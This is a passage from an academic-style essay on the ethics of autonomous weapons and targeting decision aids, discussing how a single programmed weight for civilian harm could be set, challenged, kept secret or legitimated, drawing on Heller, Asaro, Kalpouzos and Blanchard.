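Heller doubts that sparing lawful targets makes war more humane. He thinks the unintended consequences of sparing them, and the hatred and bias that accompany compassion in human beings, are likely to outweigh the benefit. For example, a headquarters that an officer spares may direct an attack on another town the next day. Whether Heller is right overall is an empirical question that Orwell's story cannot settle.

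The appeal to hope is even weaker. People in a town usually cannot tell whether a pilot or a program is choosing the target. If their lives depend on an officer's whim, they have as much reason to fear as to hope. Sharkey (2018) concludes that autonomous weapons can offend against human dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, and advises critics not to rely on dignity alone.

Shany and Shereshevsky would let a large enough reduction in suffering outweigh their objection, but only if a state first made a strong case, for example in the legal review of a new weapon.

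### One weight in thousands of attacks

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, note that people have long associated systematic killing with some of the darkest episodes in history, whereas defenders of autonomous weapons present it as an improvement. One worry about these weapons is that a program would apply the same disputed weighting of civilian harm against military advantage throughout a war.

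Suppose an army considers 100 attacks like the one on the headquarters, each expected to kill 100 civilians. If half of its commanders have a threshold of 50 deaths and half a threshold of 125, about 50 attacks will go ahead, with 5,000 expected deaths. If one program makes all the decisions, either every attack will go ahead or none will, so the expected toll is either 10,000 or zero. Someone who thinks the programmer is equally likely to choose either threshold should still expect 5,000 deaths on average. Applying one threshold to every decision therefore makes the toll more variable without raising the average.

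A weight that is too high would then cause harm everywhere, and no officer would alert others to the problem by refusing an attack. But an army that discovers the mistake can correct every copy at once, which is much easier than changing the minds of 100 commanders.

When commanders apply different standards, one town may be bombed and another spared because different officers are on duty, even if both towns have identical headquarters and equal numbers of residents. Residents of the bombed town could reasonably call this unfair. An army could reproduce this variety by programming half of its weapons to give civilian harm one weight and half to give it another, but hardly anyone would prefer that. Variety alone therefore does not make human decisions valuable.

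The danger of copying a bad weight is a reason to test the weight thoroughly and set it low at first, since an army that holds back can sometimes attack later, while deaths are irreversible. It is a weaker reason to have a person judge each strike, because a general's order can also spread a high limit for civilian harm through a human army.

### Keeping the question open

Gallie thought arguing over a contested concept could improve it, and a fixed weight might end the argument too soon. Asaro raises a similar concern about law. He describes due process as the right to question both a rule and how officials apply it, and he doubts any program can weigh contradictory views as courts do.

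A written weight can be easier to challenge than one a commander applies, which usually goes unstated. Critics can quote the written weight, work out what it implies for an attack on a bridge or a headquarters, and ask a legislature to change it.

But an army has a reason to keep a written weight secret. If the enemy learned that the limit for a headquarters was 125 deaths, it could move civilians nearby until an attack would exceed the limit. The army could still show the weight to judges or a committee of legislators, and publish it after the war. It could also have each weight expire after a few months unless a named officer renewed it and gave reasons.

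Kalpouzos warns that software can return people's own unsettled judgements to them with "the veneer of disembodied objectivity". An officer who sees "limit: 125" may think the number is an objective finding when somebody chose it. It would help to label the number with the name of the person who chose it and the strongest objection to it. None of this guarantees that anyone will listen to the people who live around the headquarters, but neither does leaving the decision to a commander.

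### Who could set a weight for everyone

If nobody yet has the authority to set a weight, states might create that authority by agreeing on a number in a treaty. Each would have some reason to be fair, because its own towns might be bombed under the same rule. But a powerful state that fights only distant wars has less to fear from a permissive number, and in a civil war the rebels and the people living under them would probably have had no part in the negotiations.

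A vote would require deciding who may take part, and that choice would matter. In the survey by Statman and colleagues, academics who gave a threshold for the headquarters tended to accept more deaths than officers or the public did. Letting both sides in a war vote together would not solve the problem, because a country of 60 million people could outvote an enemy of 6 million on how many of the enemy's civilians it may kill.

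Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose setting limits on risk. They would rate each weapon, in a particular setting, by the severity and likelihood of the harm it might cause, on a scale from negligible to extreme. A forum that included armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations would then decide how much risk to tolerate. To show how the forum could weigh its principles, they use a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, which in this case becomes

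priority of protection = (harm to protection × value of protection) ÷ (importance of the gain × value of security).

The higher the result, the stronger the case for protecting civilians, and a result of 1 means the two sides balance. Suppose the forum is considering a weapon that attacks headquarters in towns, and all its members rate both the harm and the gain at 4. Members who value protection at 4 and security at 2 get (4 × 4) ÷ (4 × 2) = 2 and reject the weapon. Members with those values reversed get 0.5 and accept it. The formula shows that they disagree about values, but it gives neither group a reason to change theirs.

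Blanchard and colleagues decline to set the numbers, because there is no consensus on them and any choice could look arbitrary. They also acknowledge that it is difficult to define a global community that could legitimately assess the risks. A forum of states would leave out many people who live under rebel rule, and a forum of experts would leave out most of the people the weapons may kill. Still, an imperfect forum that hears from some potential victims has a better claim to set a weight than a programmer or a commander acting alone.

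The approach that best protects residents would be to attack only when every party's standard permits it. But this is not neutral either, because people whom a forgone attack would have saved may object that it gives their lives too little weight. It would also encourage each side to propose an extremely low limit on civilian harm and put its headquarters among civilians. Somebody would have to decide which standards were reasonable enough to count, which would restart the argument about values.

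### Decision aids

The case against decision aids is different, because an officer still decides. Asaro himself suggests using software as an adviser if it ever judges proportionality better than people do. Shany and Shereshevsky also exempt decision aids from their objection. An officer who usually follows the software has chosen to do so and can still refuse, so he or she remains responsible, much as soldiers under heavy pressure do.

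Officers do not necessarily defer to software, either. Shany and Shereshevsky cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which national security experts were less likely to start military action when AI rather than people had analysed the intelligence.

But a formal power to refuse may make little difference in practice. Schwarz and Renic describe a process in which one person can approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Kalpouzos therefore thinks that keeping a human in the process is not enough, and warns that people may become the "killer robots". If 100 hurried commanders accept every judgement from the same decision aid, its way of weighing civilian harm against military advantage spreads as widely as it would through autonomous weapons.

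Heller replies that deference is harmful only when the software is inaccurate, and that when it is accurate, the greater danger is that officers will ignore it. This is a good defence of aids that estimate how many people are in a building, because investigators can check the estimate. It does not work for an aid that labels the attack on the headquarters "proportionate", because people with thresholds of 50 and 125 cannot agree on what an accurate label would be. An officer with enough time would still have to choose between those thresholds and sign the decision.
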